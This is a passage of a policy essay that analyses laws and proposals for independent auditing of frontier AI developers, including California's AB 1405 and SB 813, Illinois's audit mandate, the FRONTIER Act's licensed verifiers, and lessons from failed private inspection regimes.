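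Most of these duties have not begun. The FRONTIER Act was still before a House committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, although AI Frontiers reported that the bill had failed. The legislature dropped a provision in an earlier version that would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private body's standards.

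The European Union comes closest to having a legal duty of independent evaluation already in force. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models. They can skip this if a model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search early for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception is understandable while the field is so small, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

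### When breaking a promise is illegal

The White House Accord has no legal force of its own. According to a National Law Review article, it commits each company to four layers of checks: internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord doesn't define independence, set testing standards or require anyone to publish the results.

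A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break consumer-protection law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that because the commitments are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish companies that fail to keep them. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it.

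Facebook is the best-known example. In 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled, and the order required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which reported in 2017 that the privacy controls were working effectively. The assessment period included December 2015, when Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The new settlement let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers said.

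The law had required an audit from the start, but the audit did little for users while the company chose the auditor and the auditor trusted the company's managers. The FTC strengthened the audit only after the scandal.

Consumer law is a limited remedy for broken safety commitments. A vague promise is as hard to prove false under consumer law as in a prospectus, and a company can openly withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. The law protects consumers from deception, but many of the people at risk are not the company's consumers.

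States can bring their own cases. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. The state still has to prove its allegations in court. Published findings by outside investigators could matter in cases like this even if the investigators cannot punish anyone, because a court can order a company to produce the records behind a disputed finding.

The Cato Institute welcomes the Accord's flexibility but worries that it sets no limits on what the government may do to enforce it. It asks who will decide whether controls are robust, and whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Both questions matter to the public as well as to companies, because an official with wide discretion could ignore a favoured company's broken promise but punish a rival for breaking one.

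### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would probably count.

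The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these standards of independence, objectivity and integrity:

- An auditor may not take the work if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit is not, by itself, such a tie.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
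- Individuals may not seek, solicit, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or materially participated in it.
- It must use independent, objective and impartial professional judgement when it plans, conducts and reports the audit.
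- The people it assigns must between them have the knowledge, skills and abilities that the audit requires, including any specialised expertise.
- It must follow any further professional standards that the state agency in charge adopts.

If the work counted as a covered audit, these rules would affect some existing arrangements. Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's products would probably disqualify it from auditing Anthropic. The METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during the November study would have had to stop the talks or leave the study, but could have accepted a job the day after the study ended. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the legislature removed that rule.

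Licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from the list if they follow their own profession's standards, which also cover independence and competence. The exemption avoids duplicate rules, but it leaves complaints against them to the accountancy board, which has little experience of AI.

The law also leaves the auditor's main financial incentive in place, because the company still chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year.

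The auditor has to tell the company what it could not examine and how to correct each fault, but nobody has to publish the report. Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond. But outsiders who cannot read the audit will rarely know whether to complain.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier of auditors, which the state will designate as IVOs if they show expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge the company market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The state must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The state may also consult consumer, labour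 and civil society groups "as appropriate", so people at risk are not guaranteed a role.

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to move faster. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, his Executive Order N-9-26 brings the IVO criteria forward to May 2027 and the register forward to either May or December 2027 (the summary gives both dates). The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside frontier developers, having IVOs verify safety frameworks, and creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify.

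### What an audit is worth in court

If someone sues a developer for harm that its model caused, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, provided the audit followed a standard that the state has identified under the law. The developer could present the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the person suing could answer that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored its findings. According to the summary on Mondaq, the provision's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour.

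Even this modest effect could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion lawsuit, and an audit would lower its chance of losing from 50 to 40 per cent. The audit would save it an expected $10 million a year (1 per cent × 10 percentage points × $10 billion), while moderate assurance might cost $1 million or more. The developer would have good reason to commission an audit voluntarily, but it would also have reason to look for an easy one if courts could not tell it from a rigorous one.

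An audit makes people safer when the auditor finds a fault and the developer repairs it. If the audit only helps the developer's defence in court, victims recover less money and the developer has less reason to prevent harm. California's wording allows a judge to distinguish the two cases, which is a strong reason to prefer it to the shield in the earlier bill.

Connecticut may go further. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) described a pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department would approve up to five verifiers and a policy institute would evaluate the results. According to AI Frontiers, certification would help companies in court but not shield them completely. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a safe harbour in the state's new AI law that gives participants a presumption of compliance with consumer-protection and privacy laws, though this may be separate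 from the pilot. A presumption puts more of the burden on the person who was harmed, who would have the least access to the company's records.

### A duty to hire an auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. A developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite an auditor, which addresses one of the main objections to METR's position at Anthropic.

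Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company broke the law could harm it further. But a developer that compared only the fine with the profit from releasing a model a month early would release it early.

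European penalties can be much larger. The EU's AI Act allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $70 billion, 3 per cent is $2.1 billion. The fines apply to breaches of the duties in the Act; breaking the voluntary Code is not itself an offence.

Illinois could also lose its audit requirement before the first audits take place. According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. One national standard would spare developers from complying with many different ones, but an override would leave people worse off if Congress then weakened the federal audits or failed to fund their supervision.

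### How a finding could stop a model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines all four powers. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

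The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and practices were adequate, and the government would have to set minimum contents for every framework. Both provisions partly address the objection that a developer can write itself an easy standard. Developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The IVO would also examine models that only the company's employees use.

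Suppose an IVO reported on 1 March that a company's biological-weapons filters did not run on one channel. The government and the company would receive the report at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. By 15 March the company would have to tell the IVO how it was addressing the fault, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether that was enough. By 31 March the company would have to send the government a response and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the fault posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

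An IVO would also have seven days to report if new information invalidated an earlier reassuring finding. There was no such mechanism for METR's July finding about automated research at Anthropic.

The bill is less definite about what happens between a written response and an emergency order. A company that refused access, failed to respond or misled the government could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. But the bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when a company must make the repairs an IVO recommends. Until they did, a company might respond to every finding on time and still reject most of the advice.

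Under the bill, IVOs would also decide how much risk is acceptable. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. That judgment depends on values as well as facts, yet the developer would choose and pay the IVO that makes it.

Government rules could narrow the IVO's discretion. The bill requires officials to put draft rules through notice and comment. This would give the public more influence over audit standards than any of the 2026 access agreements does, although well-funded companies usually submit the most detailed comments.

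### The case for licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea behind such laws, which she calls "regulatory markets". She wrote an early version with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe below some level, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks the regulators instead of writing every technical rule.

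Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposes a voluntary version called "private governance", in which developers that submit to an approved private body gain protection from some lawsuits. AI Frontiers reports that Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, has turned his idea into model legislation.

Expertise is a strong argument for licensing third-party verifiers. Government rules that prescribe particular tests can become obsolete within months, and agencies struggle to match developers' salaries. Fathom, in its statement on the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for letting verifiers improve their methods while holding them to one public standard. The government could license several groups with different tests for dangerous biology and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable, so it would not need to know the best test in advance.

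However, competition improves verification only if the customer wants better verification. A developer may prefer an IVO that works quickly and finds little. The threat of losing a licence counters this only if it is credible. In the earlier example, a lenient auditor could expect $18 million in future fees and a critical one $2 million. If the government has a one-in-ten chance each year of catching a lenient IVO and revoking its licence, the IVO's yearly chance of keeping its client falls from 90 to 81 per cent, and its expected future fees fall to about $8.5 million. It still does better than the critical IVO unless the government's yearly chance of catching it rises to about 44 per cent. An IVO with many clients would be more careful, because it would lose all of them if its licence were revoked.

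Under the FRONTIER Act, victims could add little to this pressure by suing. A licensed IVO could be liable for a catastrophe only if someone proved by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, since few organisations would accept a $2 million job that exposed them to a $10 billion lawsuit, but the Act would protect even an IVO whose carelessness had contributed to the catastrophe.

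### Where licensing failed

A government-approved inspector can miss a fraud. In Europe, medical device manufacturers choose and pay the private "notified bodies" that governments authorise to check them. From 1998 to 2008, the German firm TÜV Rheinland visited the French company PIP eight times to check how it made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit beforehand and never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP was secretly filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

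The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies, the publicly licensed inspectors of device manufacturers, had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act on signs that something was wrong, but the law had not clearly required the checks most likely to catch a dishonest manufacturer. Newer European rules require unannounced visits at least once every five years.

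A government may also hesitate to punish verifiers if there are very few of them. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms remained. In 2005, KPMG admitted to helping clients evade billions of dollars in taxes, but American prosecutors deferred the charges amid concern that a conviction would leave only three. If only two IVOs could assess automated research and every very large developer needed one of them, revoking one IVO's licence might leave several developers unable to comply.

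Both an IVO and the office that licenses it could be subject to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The IVO might depend on developers' fees, and the office on their advice. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how independent the IVOs were. These reports would help outsiders notice capture, but Congress would still have to act to correct it.

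Business groups have objected to early audit mandates. The California Chamber of Commerce and other opponents of a 2025 version of AB 1405 considered it premature because comprehensive standards and enough qualified auditors did not yet exist, according to the California Legislature. This is a good reason to introduce duties in stages, but a weaker reason to wait for the market to supply auditors, since few firms will train them without customers.

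### Governments that do the testing themselves

A government can also employ the testers. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it has no client to please. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, can replace its leaders, and members of Parliament can question its decisions. This gives it a clearer mandate than METR, which appointed itself. Its officials can also see secret intelligence about biological or cyber threats that a private auditor could not.

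No statute lets the Institute demand a model or a company's records. It relies on voluntary agreements, much as METR does, so a developer can limit what the Institute sees without breaking the law. The Institute has described its tests as incomplete evidence about a system's safety and does not certify systems as safe. Its tests could inform an audit of safety commitments but could not replace one.

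Governments have conflicts of interest too. The department that runs the Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using their technology in public services. A harsh report might embarrass ministers who had praised the companies. The US government buys AI for its armed forces and has tried to restrict Anthropic's business during a dispute over military uses. An official tester there might be too lenient with a favoured supplier or too severe with a company that had refused the government's demands.

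Secrecy makes either bias harder to detect. In August 2026, the White House met leading AI companies to end confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but it kept its rulebook private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The following month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that a government that reviews frontier models itself needs public oversight. Citizens have little reason to believe test results if officials won't explain them or let anyone check them.

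The EU's AI Office has stronger powers than Britain's institute. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information and access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. METR already has a contract with the AI Office, so it could carry out one assessment at a developer's invitation and another with public authority. The developer would have much less control over whether the second took place.

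Public testers could also check private ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat measurements that exposed false reports in Gujarat. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment, and an auditor checking its own work would have an incentive to get the same answer.
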